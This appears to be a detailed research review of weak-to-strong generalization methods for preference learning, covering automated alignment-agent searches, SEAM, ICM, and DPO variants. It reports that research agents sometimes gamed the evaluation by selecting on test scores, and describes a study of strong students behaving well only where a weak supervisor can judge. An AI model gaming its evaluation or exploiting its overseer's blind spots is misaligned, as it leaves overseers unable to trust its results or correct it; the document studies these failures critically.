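The MDL curriculum is the simplest because it changes only the order of training. The student trains for two epochs on the half of the pairs where the supervisor is most confident. It then trains for three epochs on all the pairs at half the learning rate, so that the noisier labels don't undo what it learned from the cleaner ones. Its score of 0.68 is surprisingly high for such a small change, since training on confident labels alone, one of the human baselines, scored no more than 0.23. Either the second phase matters a lot, or results in this setting depend heavily on details such as the learning rate, which the agents could adjust to suit the test set.

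The epiplexity method first replaces the weak labels with the student's predictions of them. It splits the training data in two, trains a copy of the student on each half, and has each copy label the half it hasn't seen. A copy therefore can't repeat one of the supervisor's mistakes just by memorising it. The method then records how far the loss on each pair falls in a trial training run. If the loss hardly falls, the label probably fits no pattern, so the method takes the 40% of pairs whose loss falls least and moves their labels towards 0.5. It then trains a student on all the pairs, including those with adjusted labels. This should remove many of the supervisor's random errors, but both copies can still learn its systematic ones.

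Overlap density keeps the supervisor's labels but uses the student's internal representations to decide which ones to trust. It turns each pair into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from one layer of the student before finetuning. It then scores the pair on four questions:

1. Can a simple classifier, trained on other pairs, predict this pair's weak label from the embedding?
2. Do the pairs with the most similar embeddings have the same weak label?
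3. Are there many similar pairs nearby?
4. Is the supervisor moderately confident, ideally at about 89%?

The fourth test penalizes labels close to 100%, on the theory that a small model produces such confident labels only when it relies on a shortcut. The student then trains on the best-scoring half of the pairs. Wen and colleagues call this one of the more "alien" ideas. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's experiment on linear classifiers, in which the student discarded random errors without help but kept the learnable ones, because a learnable mistake would easily pass the first two tests.

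### Combining the supervisor's labels with the student's own judgement

The two highest-scoring methods in the table draw most heavily on what the student already thinks about the answers.

The EM posterior method treats the weak label as evidence that may be wrong. Before any finetuning, it prompts the student to choose between A and B, using several wordings and both orders of the answers. Each prompt gives a margin, log P(A) − log P(B), which is positive when the student assigns A the higher probability, so three wordings would give six margins. The method uses these margins to set a prior probability that A is better.

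The method also estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of pairs. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the size and stability of the student's margins, and whether the two models agree. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources:

P(A better | weak label, margins) ∝ P(weak label | A better) × P(A better | margins).

Suppose the student's margins give A a probability of 0.80, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 65% of the time on pairs like this, the new label for A is

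(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) = 0.68.

The student would now train towards A, against the supervisor's choice. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time on such pairs, the same calculation would give 0.31, and the student would train towards the supervisor's choice instead. (These numbers are invented.) The method trains the student on the new labels, uses the improved student to estimate the supervisor's errors again, and recalculates the labels. It does this twice. The "EM" in the method's name stands for expectation–maximization, a standard way of alternating between guessing hidden labels and refitting a model to them.

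The 0.93 method begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of looking for a model's own sense of true and false in its hidden states without using any labels. The steps are:

1. Show the student every training pair in both orders, and fit a probe to each layer that separates "the first answer is better" from "the second is better". Keep the layer where the probe fits best.
2. The probe finds a direction but can't tell which end of it means "better". Choose the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
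3. Where the probe and the supervisor agree on a pair, give the pair a high weight. Where they disagree, give it a very low one.
4. Draw a new training set according to these weights, and train the student on it for one pass with the supervisor's soft labels.
5. Make small random changes to the student's weights, keep moving in the directions that make its predictions more confident and consistent, and repeat. This is the evolution strategy, and it uses no labels at all.
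6. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The third step can make the labels much more accurate. For example, if a supervisor is right on 65% of pairs, a probe is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent, then both are right on 52% of pairs and both are wrong on 7%. When they agree, they are therefore right 88% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct.

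Consistency in the fifth step means that the student's choice doesn't change when the answers swap places. If p and p′ are the probabilities that the student gives to the first-listed answer in the two orders, then

consistency = 1 − |p − (1 − p′)|.

A student that gives 0.9 to the same answer in both orders has p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, and scores 1. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first scores 0.2.

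An ordinary reward model would always score 1 on this measure, because swapping the order of the answers can't change its choice. So the fifth step would reward such a model only for confidence. Some of the 0.93 may come from correcting an order bias that OpenAI's reward models could not have had.

The averaging in the sixth step could also inflate the result. The server scores whatever predictions an agent submits, apparently against a fixed ceiling. Averaging 16 models usually improves accuracy however they were trained, so it would probably have helped models trained on true labels too. With a supervisor at 65% and a ceiling at 75%, an extra 1.5 points from averaging would add 0.15 to PGR even if the weak labels drew out no more of the student's knowledge.

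### Does the weak supervision still do any work?

The three lower-scoring methods clearly depend on the weak supervisor's labels, because their information about which answer is better comes from the supervisor. The other two could in principle work with far fewer labels. The CCS probe needs labels only to determine which end of its direction corresponds to the better answer, and a few dozen labels that are right 65% of the time would usually be enough. The method also uses the weak labels later for weighting and training, but Wen and colleagues report no run with the labels removed or shuffled, so it is unknown how much the labels contribute.

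The human baselines give some indirect evidence that the weak labels matter. Unsupervised elicitation, which doesn't use those labels, scored at most 0.23, so the student's own judgement, at least as the researchers extracted it, was not enough for a high score. The agents may have found better ways to extract that judgement, or they may have gained most from combining it with the weak labels, since both are imperfect.

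These methods depend on the student making useful predictions before it is given any weak labels. That fits the original idea of elicitation, but the methods can fail if those initial predictions are close to guesses. The 0.93 method would then have a poor probe to compare with the supervisor, and the EM method's prior would contain little information.

### How well do the results hold on other tests?

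The 0.97 is a held-out score in the sense that no model trained on the test pairs, some of which came from unfamiliar datasets. Wen and colleagues say the discovered ideas generalise well to this data. But the agents could submit predictions for these pairs as often as they liked, so the researchers describe the test set as "essentially" a validation set. They report no score on preference pairs kept entirely out of the search.

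Anthropic's researchers tried two of the methods on new tasks, where a model had to judge whether a solution to a math problem or a piece of code was correct. They let themselves retune the settings but not change the methods.

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The score of 0.47 is about twice the best score from a human-tuned method on code. The second method left the student worse than its supervisor. It relies heavily on the student's own judgement before finetuning, which was much weaker on code than on mathematics.

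The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics, which is good evidence that it did more than fit the quirks of HelpSteer's chat preferences. But both new tasks have correct answers, and weak-to-strong training had already done better on tasks of that kind in OpenAI's experiments. The results therefore don't show whether the method works on preferences collected by other people.

### Why did the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 show no clear gain?

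The trial on Sonnet 4 did use different preferences, from a chat helpfulness dataset. Wen and colleagues applied the EM posterior method to this dataset using Anthropic's production training systems. Their best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The method tested in this trial scored 0.78 in the original search, and the researchers describe it only as one of the top-performing ideas. They report no trial of the 0.93 or 0.97 method on a production model. Accounts of the trial often say that it tested the winning method. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the claim.

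Wen and colleagues blame the student's small margins. When they asked the base model to choose A or B on the production comparisons, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Under the formula above, if the student gives each answer a probability of 0.50 and the supervisor is right 65% of the time, the new label is 0.65 for whichever answer the supervisor chose. The student then trains on roughly the same labels as in naive finetuning.

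The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why a far more capable model would have weaker preferences than one with 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the more capable model's preferences. They read its preference from a single token, and didn't try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to the full answers. It is also possible, though they don't discuss it, that the production comparisons were harder to decide. Even a strong judge may put the odds near 50% when comparing two good answers from capable chatbots, and in that case no way of asking would help much.

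The result is also too imprecise to show that the method doesn't work at scale. It is one trial of one method, and a gain within the noise could still be a small real improvement. Wen and colleagues expect how well some ideas work to depend on model size. They think ideas involving reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt, which mostly failed on the small models, might do better on larger ones.

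### Choosing the best of many attempts

The agents had access to true-label scores, which gave them the same kind of help as ground-truth early stopping. Early stopping uses these scores only to choose among versions of one student, while the agents could also use them to choose among methods, settings and random seeds.

As with early stopping, part of the best score may be luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make this point in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* about their follow-up experiment, where the reported result was the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 in PGR, the best score would be about 0.13 too high on average. Luck of this kind could raise a score to 0.97 from 0.84, but not from 0.23.

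Repeated selection is more worrying, because each round can build on the last. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test set, and used it to train the next generation. The true labels therefore influenced the training through the test scores, even though the agent never saw them. Agents also sometimes gamed the evaluation, and Anthropic says the researchers disqualified the entries they caught doing this.

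Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed this behaviour only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Testing on out-of-distribution data didn't always expose it. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the datasets also scored well on the out-of-distribution test sets.

Wen and colleagues worried that the agents would keep adding tricks until a method worked on only one dataset, so they tracked the complexity of the code. It grew at first, then stayed nearly level while PGR kept rising. This makes that kind of overfitting less likely, although a simple method can still have settings that suit only one test set.

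Selection matters less if the search only supplies candidates for later testing. Researchers could search for methods on tasks where people know the answers, then apply them where nobody does. A method's score on data the search never used would then matter much more than its score in the search. For preference data, the trial on Sonnet 4 is the only such evidence so far.

### What have others made of it since April?

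The findings do not appear to have been independently replicated, although the code and datasets are public. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a third-party summary of the repository, lists ready-made versions of the baselines. It also warns that one way of running the software locally may expose the true labels to the agents. Someone who wanted to check the findings with little compute could start with the MDL curriculum, which needs no search and only two rounds of ordinary finetuning.

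The follow-up by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, fixes several weaknesses of the first design but studies a different problem. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. For each of ten failures, they optimised performance on three to five benchmarks together, with another hidden from them. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. When the agents optimised on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is a further reason to doubt that the 0.97 would hold elsewhere, because the search for weak-to-strong methods had used only one preference test set. However, the new study involved no weak supervisor and didn't test the earlier methods.

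Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more sceptical about where such work leads. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they cite the weak-to-strong study as an example of agents optimising against an alignment metric. People still have to judge whether a higher score reflects a real improvement and whether that improvement extends beyond the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is often unreliable on such questions, and that the errors remaining after optimisation tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

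Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted in *Import AI 454* that humans had contributed by assigning the agents their starting directions. The evidence on how much this helped is mixed. Giving the agents different directions made the weak-to-strong search faster and raised its final score, but in the August study, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

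## Does it help to change the labels or to skip the reward model?

Changing where the labels come from has helped on some preference datasets. Most of the gain comes from the strong model's own judgement, and the gain largely disappears where that judgement is poor. The best methods from the automated search also relied on the strong model's judgement. Papers on methods that skip the reward model report good win rates, but in two of the three methods described below, the student also learns from human choices, so those two results don't show how much of the student's ability a weak supervisor can elicit on its own.

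### Letting the strong model explain and the weak model decide

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from two problems with labelling. The weak model may lack a fact it needs to judge a pair of answers, and the strong model, which could correct the labels, has not yet been taught what people want. In their example, a user asks a chatbot for its opinion on immigration policy. One answer declines to take a side, and the other criticises current policy. The weak model may not know that the subject is sensitive, while the strong model may confidently choose the second answer because it seems more helpful.

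Their method, SEAM, has the strong model write an explanation of each pair and leaves the choice to the weak model:

1. The strong model picks the most relevant of 11 written principles, such as "logical" or "privacy protection", and explains how the two answers measure up to it.
2. It adds another principle and writes a new explanation. The search continues as long as the explanations make the strong model surer of its own choice. If one doesn't, the model tries a different principle, and it stops if that fails too.
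3. The weak model reads the last explanation that helped and chooses an answer.
4. The researchers discard the half of the pairs with the lowest-scoring explanations and train the student on the rest.

An explanation's score is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and p is the probability that the strong model gives to answer 1 after reading the explanation. The score is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.12 when p is 0.7, and about 0.53 when p is 0.9. It measures confidence and takes no account of whether the choice is right. The weak model has the last word on each label, but the strong model's confidence determines which explanation it reads and which pairs stay in the training set.

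Li and colleagues used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to supervise the base model Qwen2-7B, with 5,000 pairs from each of six datasets. Unlike OpenAI's supervisors, theirs had no training on the datasets' true labels and judged from a prompt that listed the principles. Their student learned to name the better answer in words instead of giving each answer a score, as OpenAI's did.

The table shows accuracy on test pairs. In the fourth column, the strong model labelled the training pairs itself and then trained on those labels.

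| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive student | Student using its own labels | SEAM student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 61.1% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| HelpSteer | 62.6% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 44.5% | 38.7% | 42.4% | 50.2% | 64.1% |
| CaiHarmless | 53.6% | 52.4% | 51.9% | 52.3% | 91.9% |
| Anthropic, both kinds | 51.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% | 57.4% | 55.5% |
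| SafeRLHF | 54.2% | 49.7% | 53.1% | 54.6% | 50.3% |
| Average | 54.5% | 56.0% | 58.3% | 60.1% | 67.8% |

PGR calculated from the averages is 11% for naive finetuning, 29% for the student's own labels and 42% for SEAM. The 11% combines large gains on helpfulness with losses on three other datasets, so its similarity to OpenAI's result is misleading.

On the two helpfulness datasets, SEAM did no better than the student's own labels, so giving the supervisor the final decision added nothing measurable there. SEAM's advantage comes mainly from Anthropic Harmless, where it raised accuracy from 44.5% to 50.2%. This is a PGR of 29%, but it only moves the student from below chance to about chance. On CaiHarmless, where training on true labels added 38 points, SEAM recovered none of the gap.

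Some of the ceilings are also doubtful. The model trained on both kinds of Anthropic data reached only 55.5%, although separate models reached 69.6% on the helpful part and 64.1% on the harmless part. On SafeRLHF the ceiling model did worse than the supervisor, so there was no gap to recover.

Low PGR alone would not reveal how naive training failed on Anthropic Harmless. The supervisor labeled only 42.6% of the training pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. The student trained on those labels fell to 38.7% on the test pairs, below its supervisor. Li and colleagues say that models without training in harmlessness tend to choose the more helpful answer, which in this dataset is often the wrong one. If so, training on the weak labels drew out the student's knowledge of helpfulness instead of harmlessness, and the student applied it more consistently than its supervisor did.

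SEAM depends heavily on the principles. With the full search but no filtering, the weak model's labels were right 60.7% of the time on average, compared with 54.6% without help. When the strong model gave its explanations without any principles, label accuracy was 51.7%, lower than with no help. Li and colleagues also had two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers in front of the weak one, and its labels were then right only 50.5% of the time.

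Filtering raised label accuracy to 66.3%, but this was partly because it kept easy pairs. On CaiHarmless, filtering raised label accuracy from 56.9% to 68.2%, but the student's test accuracy fell from 54.4% to 52.3%.

The benefit also depends on the student. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on three datasets with Llama 3 8B, SEAM averaged 54.9%, against 54.5% for the student's own labels and 61.3% for the ceiling. That fits SEAM's poor in-distribution results in the comparison by Le and colleagues.

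### Labels without a supervisor

If most of the gain comes from the student's own labels, developers could leave the supervisor out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). Developers use a pretrained model to search for a set of labels that fit together, then train the same model on those labels.

The search tries to maximise

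score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. A contradiction is a logical conflict, such as labelling A better than B and B better than A.

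In the paper's example, a model must label as true or false the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Labeling the first two true and their reverses false is consistent, but so is the opposite labeling. The model's understanding of harmlessness favors the first. Given that honesty is more harmless than lying, the model predicts that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking tests, and it assigns this pattern a higher probability than the inverted one.

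The search starts with a few random labels and adds examples one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It normally keeps only changes that raise the score, but early on it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score so that it can recover from a bad start. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately when every starting label was wrong.

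The researchers tested ICM with the Llama 3.1 70B base model and 2,048 training pairs from Alpaca, a set of preference comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained this way reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for the same model trained on human labels and 65.2% for one trained on GPT-4o labels. The CCS probe, which uses only consistency, reached 53.0%.

The human-labelled model isn't a proper ceiling, though. Each Alpaca training pair had a label from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four, so training on majority labels might have produced a higher score. The lead of 2.5 points is also fairly small for 933 test pairs. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of those pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points.

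ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, whereas in OpenAI's experiments random errors did less harm than a weak model's errors. This may be because ICM's errors come from the student itself. Training on them may do little extra harm, since the student would probably make many of those mistakes anyway and the labels fit what it has already learned.

One experiment came closer to the future problem by using human supervisors. Five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written and were right about 60% of the time on the test pairs. A model trained on ICM's labels reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% it reached with true labels. Examples labelled by the annotators did not bring out its full ability. But the author's gender is a fact, so human disagreement doesn't limit how well a model can predict it.

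The researchers also compared reward models on production data, and a later version of the paper reports results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs, the unsupervised reward models averaged 0.69 for Haiku and 0.79 for Sonnet on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. ICM slightly outperformed the same number of human labels for Haiku but did worse on average for Sonnet. Most of the reward models were close to chance on two difficult parts of the test, one on chat and one on mathematics, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 0.66 there.

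The human-supervised models provide a ceiling for these comparisons because they used the same data and base models. There is no PGR because no weak supervisor was involved. Only the stronger model gained more from human labels than from its own, which counts slightly against the hope that elicitation improves with capability. The researchers still expect unsupervised methods to do better than human supervision once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks. They may be right, but this test used production-quality human labels, so it provides little evidence about labels from people who can't follow the answers.

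Unsupervised elicitation may have done so poorly as a baseline in the automated search because the student model was small, at 4 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than true labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and roughly matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one.

ICM works only if the model already has the relevant concept, and increasing the model's size alone doesn't remove this limitation. The researchers built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked Llama 70B to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model didn't associate good poems with the sun. A weak supervisor that had learned this preference could have taught it to the model. Preferences probably include many choices of this kind, such as a company's rules about tone or about when a chatbot should refuse, so someone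 still has to specify them.

### Training the chatbot directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β log[P(answer) / P₀(answer)] as the answer's reward, where P is the chatbot's probability of giving the answer, P₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the preferred answer's reward relative to the rejected answer's.

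Researchers usually evaluate the resulting chatbots by their win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers their answers to an opponent's. To calculate how much of the gap the student recovered, they would need win rates for the weak model, the student and a strong model trained on true labels, all against the same opponent.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use the DPO reward to transfer training from a small model to a large one. They train the small model on preferences and measure how much this changed the probability of each answer. They then train the large model to change its own probabilities in the same direction, with the loss

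loss = (1 / answer length) × [γ log(P / P₀ for the strong model) − log(P / P₀ for the weak model)]².

The constant γ controls how far the strong model's probabilities shift. Suppose training made the small model 1.22 times as likely to give an answer, a log ratio of 0.2. With γ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the strong model's log ratio is 2.0, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely to give that answer. This amplification is one reason the strong model can end up with a stronger preference than the small model had.

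In a dialogue experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data to supervise a 7-billion-parameter one. The student had a higher win rate than a 7-billion-parameter model trained by DPO on the human preferences themselves. The DPO model is a kind of ceiling, but it may be a low one, because the researchers report that DPO was hard to tune. In a separate test, their method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, from 39.7 to 49.6.

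But the student in the dialogue experiment had help from the true labels. Before the transfer, Zhu and colleagues finetuned it on only the answers that people had preferred, and they used preferred answers for the transfer too. Rejected answers also worked for the transfer in their tests, which suggests that the small model's signal matters, but the earlier finetuning had still shown the student what people chose.

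Their summarisation experiment avoids this problem. The small model learned from a simple programmed reward for summaries within a set range of lengths, and the large model learned only from the change in the small one. The large model did about as well as one trained directly on the reward by reinforcement learning. But a small model can learn to stay within the range almost perfectly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the supervisor makes mistakes.

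In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave the student no human labels. Their weak teachers were base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 2 70B. The teachers learned from human-approved answers to half of the prompts and then wrote their own answers to the rest. The student trained on those written answers instead of on the teachers' choices between answers.

The teachers and the student then trained on each other's answers for up to three rounds. DPO requires preference pairs, which MACPO builds without anyone judging the answers. The preferred answer comes from another model, and the rejected one comes from a copy of the model being trained that the researchers had trained to behave badly. When several teachers answer a prompt, the student learns from the answer that is least surprising to it, on the theory that surprising answers are more likely to contain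 mistakes.

Penalising a model's own bad answers may be more useful than penalising those from another source, because those are the mistakes it is likely to make. Lyu and colleagues report that both the student and the teachers improved, according to automatic measures and human judges, and that more teachers led to better students. Their research questions cover rival methods, the number of teachers, the teachers' progress and the contribution of each component, but not how close the student came to a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the human data. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap MACPO recovered.

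### A weak model that only selects words

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the weak model only to select which tokens the large model trains on. Its method, SePO, trains a small "oracle" model with DPO and uses the change in the oracle's probabilities to score every token in the preference data. The large model then trains on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in preferred answers and the lowest scores in rejected ones.

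Trained using SePO with a 410-million-parameter oracle, a Pythia model nearly 17 times as large as the oracle reached a win rate of 13% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbot answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and, in this version, corrects for length. The same model scored 5% before preference training and 12.8% after ordinary DPO on all the tokens. The DPO score is the closest thing to a ceiling, and with 805 prompts, the difference between it and SePO's score is well within sampling error.

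In this experiment, GPT-4's ratings, rather than a weak model's labels, determined which answer in each UltraFeedback pair was better. The experiment shows how much a poor selector can reduce the benefit of good labels. With a 70-million-parameter oracle, the large model reached only about 5.7%, barely better than with no preference training.

SePO also did better than ordinary DPO on Anthropic's early preference pairs. DPO lowered Llama 2 Chat 13B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. The paper calls this "weak data supervision", but people supplied the labels, and "weak" refers to the quality of the answers.

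### Pleasing the supervisor only where it can judge

A high win rate could also hide bad behaviour that the weak supervisor never had a chance to correct. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang and colleagues asked whether a strong student might behave well on what its supervisor understands and badly on what the supervisor doesn't. In their example, which involves identifying drugs, the student notices during training that its supervisor doesn't know about amphetamine. It then misbehaves on a question about methamphetamine, which the supervisor doesn't know about either.

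To look for this, they gave students a second goal that conflicted with the first, such as helpfulness when the first was harmlessness, and examined which harmlessness cases the students got wrong. They report that the pattern appeared both in reward models and in models trained directly on preferences, and that it was stronger when the student was much stronger than its supervisor.

They call this deception, but a student could produce the same pattern without any plan to deceive. Where the supervisor knows little, its soft labels tend to be close to 0.5, so a competing goal will have more influence there than where the labels are clear. A weak supervisor would find this behaviour just as hard to detect, but better coverage of the uncertain cases might be enough to fix it.

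### Does a weakly trained reward model survive optimisation?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues left open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable once a chatbot was trained to maximize its scores. Remaining reliable during that training is harder than being accurate on fixed pairs, because the chatbot can write new answers that the reward model overrates. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot moves away from its starting model. Zhu and colleagues explain that the chatbot can't learn much if the penalty is too large, but can exploit the reward model's mistakes if it is too small.

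Li and colleagues ran the closest test with a real weak supervisor. They used reward models trained in different ways to label preference pairs, then trained the strong model on those labels with DPO. GPT-4o compared the strong model's responses before and after DPO on 1,000 prompts.

| Source of the preference labels | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 39.0% | 29.4% | 31.6% |
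| Naive student | 32.8% | 29.4% | 37.8% |
| Student using its own labels | 42.2% | 22.5% | 35.3% |
| SEAM student | 73.5% | 10.9% | 15.6% |
| Ceiling model | 72.7% | 8.1% | 19.2% |

Labels from the naive student made the chatbot slightly worse than it was before DPO. SEAM's labels worked as well as the ceiling model's, even though the SEAM student was 14 points less accurate than the ceiling model on Anthropic Harmless, one of the three datasets that supplied the pairs. Pairwise accuracy was evidently a poor guide to the outcome here. The test was also an easy one for the reward models, because each labelled a fixed set of existing answers, so the chatbot could not find new answers that the reward model would score too highly.

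*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes full reinforcement learning, though without a weak supervisor. In an earlier version, the researchers used ICM to label 6,000 production pairs, trained a Claude 3 Haiku reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. A reward model trained on all of these labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. They then trained a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model against each of these two reward models for 20,000 episodes. The assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons with the one trained with the human-label reward model.

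The reward model was from an older generation than the chatbot it trained. The researchers describe this as an oversight, but it makes the run somewhat more like weak supervision. They scored the comparisons with the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could share some of the errors that the assistants had learned to exploit. The run was also short. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which trained for much longer with a better reward model, won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

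In the later version, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with an unsupervised reward model matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. This is encouraging evidence that a reward model trained without human labels can withstand some optimisation. But an average taken at the end of training doesn't show whether the assistant's answers were better earlier, before it began to exploit the reward model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *unsupervised elicitation of language models* worried that overconfident reward predictions could make such exploitation much more likely.

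None of these experiments used reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on a weak supervisor's preference labels, so the 2023 question still appears to be open.

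## Why might preferences be harder to learn from a weak supervisor?

Burns and colleagues did not explain why weak labels worked so much worse on preferences than on language tasks, but they listed the question as a problem for future work. We know of no later experiment that answers it. Six explanations seem worth taking seriously. Burns and colleagues investigated two of them, low salience and the copying of mistakes, and raised a third, pretraining leakage, as a general concern. The other three are ours, as are the calculations and proposed experiments below, except where we name a source.

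### Is the concept harder to draw out?

Many of the language tasks involve judging whether an answer is correct. A large pretrained model may have a clear internal notion of correctness but a less clear one of what a ChatGPT labeller would choose. If so, equally good weak labels would draw out much less of what the student knows about preferences.

Generative finetuning is some evidence for this, because it raised PGR on preferences by 10 to 20 points without using any preference labels. Burns and colleagues also compared full finetuning on seven language tasks with a prompt that contained five correctly labelled examples. The prompt worked badly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science or ethics, so the largest models must already have had the knowledge and needed little help to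 use it. Even when a weak supervisor supplied the five labels, the largest students did about as well as naively finetuned ones, or better.

Burns and colleagues report no prompting experiment on preferences. Wen and colleagues prompted a production base model and found that it had only weak preferences between chatbot answers. This is consistent with preferences having low salience in the model, but the answers may instead have been hard to tell apart.

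A linear probe would measure salience more directly, but Burns and colleagues ran their probes only on language datasets. On those datasets, a probe on the original student reached 72% accuracy and full finetuning reached 82%. Chance is 50%, so the probe achieved 22 of finetuning's 32 points above chance, or 69%. If preferences were equally salient and full finetuning reached 75% on them, a probe should reach about 67%. A result near 55% would be strong evidence of low salience.

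Le and colleagues did probe students on preference data, but only after training. On HelpSteer3, their probe of the naive Llama student was also 4.6 points less accurate than the student, so it probably missed some of the information in the hidden states.

The salience explanation risks being circular unless salience is measured independently. If a concept counts as salient whenever weak labels elicit it, calling preferences "low salience" just restates the poor result. Burns and colleagues list the definition of salience as another open question.

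The probe could also do well on preferences. Preferences combine several qualities, such as accuracy, tone and length, and the student may represent each of them clearly. A probe trained on true labels could then learn how to weight them, even if a supervisor that overrates length teaches the student to do the same. High probe accuracy with a low PGR would therefore make the supervisor's mistakes a more likely cause than the student's representations.

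### Does the student copy its supervisor's mistakes?

The high agreement between students and supervisors shows that some copying took place. The rate of disagreement also puts a strict limit on how much a student can improve. Let a be the share of test pairs on which the student is right and the supervisor wrong, and b the share on which the supervisor is right and the student wrong. Then

disagreement = a + b

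gain in accuracy = a − b.

A student's accuracy gain over its supervisor is the share of pairs where only the student is right minus the share where only the supervisor is right, so it can't exceed the share on which they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of pairs and the student is right on 55% of those, it gains 1 percentage point. It would gain 10 only if it were right on every disagreement.

If the supervisor is right on 65% of pairs, this student repeats 84% of the supervisor's mistakes and disagrees with 7% of its correct choices. To reach a ceiling of 75% accuracy, the student would have to disagree with the supervisor on at least 10% of pairs, and probably on many more. If a student with 75% accuracy made mistakes unrelated to the supervisor's, the two would disagree on 42.5% of pairs. A student that agrees with its supervisor on nearly every pair can therefore improve on it only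 slightly, though disagreeing more often doesn't guarantee a large gain.

The agreement data give little reason to think that copying the supervisor is a special problem with preferences. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less on preferences, language tasks and chess. On the language tasks, the trend was especially strong where the supervisor was wrong, and it also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least when data is limited. For preferences, they chart agreement without stating the rates, so it is hard to say how many disagreements were corrections.

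Early stopping gives another reason for doubt. Stopping at the best point in training added about 5 points of PGR on preferences, compared with 15 on language tasks. Students therefore lost more to overfitting on the language tasks, where weak labels worked better, although they also trained for two epochs on those tasks instead of one.

The result also suggests that giving OpenAI's students fewer weak labels to imitate would have helped only a little. Each student saw each pair once, so a student stopped a tenth of the way through had trained on only a tenth of the labels. Apart from differences in the learning rate, the small improvement from ideal early stopping is therefore roughly what the best smaller dataset would have achieved.

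But early stopping can't undo mistakes that the student learns at the start. If small reward models score responses by something as easy to learn as length, the student could learn that bias along with the useful part of the labels. Stopping early enough to avoid the bias would then lose the useful part too.

An experiment could settle this by fixing the error rate and changing which pairs have the wrong labels. Burns and colleagues did this on language datasets. They started from the true labels and flipped as many as a weak model gets wrong, choosing the examples in several ways:

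- at random;
- the longest or the shortest prompts;
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident;
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently right.

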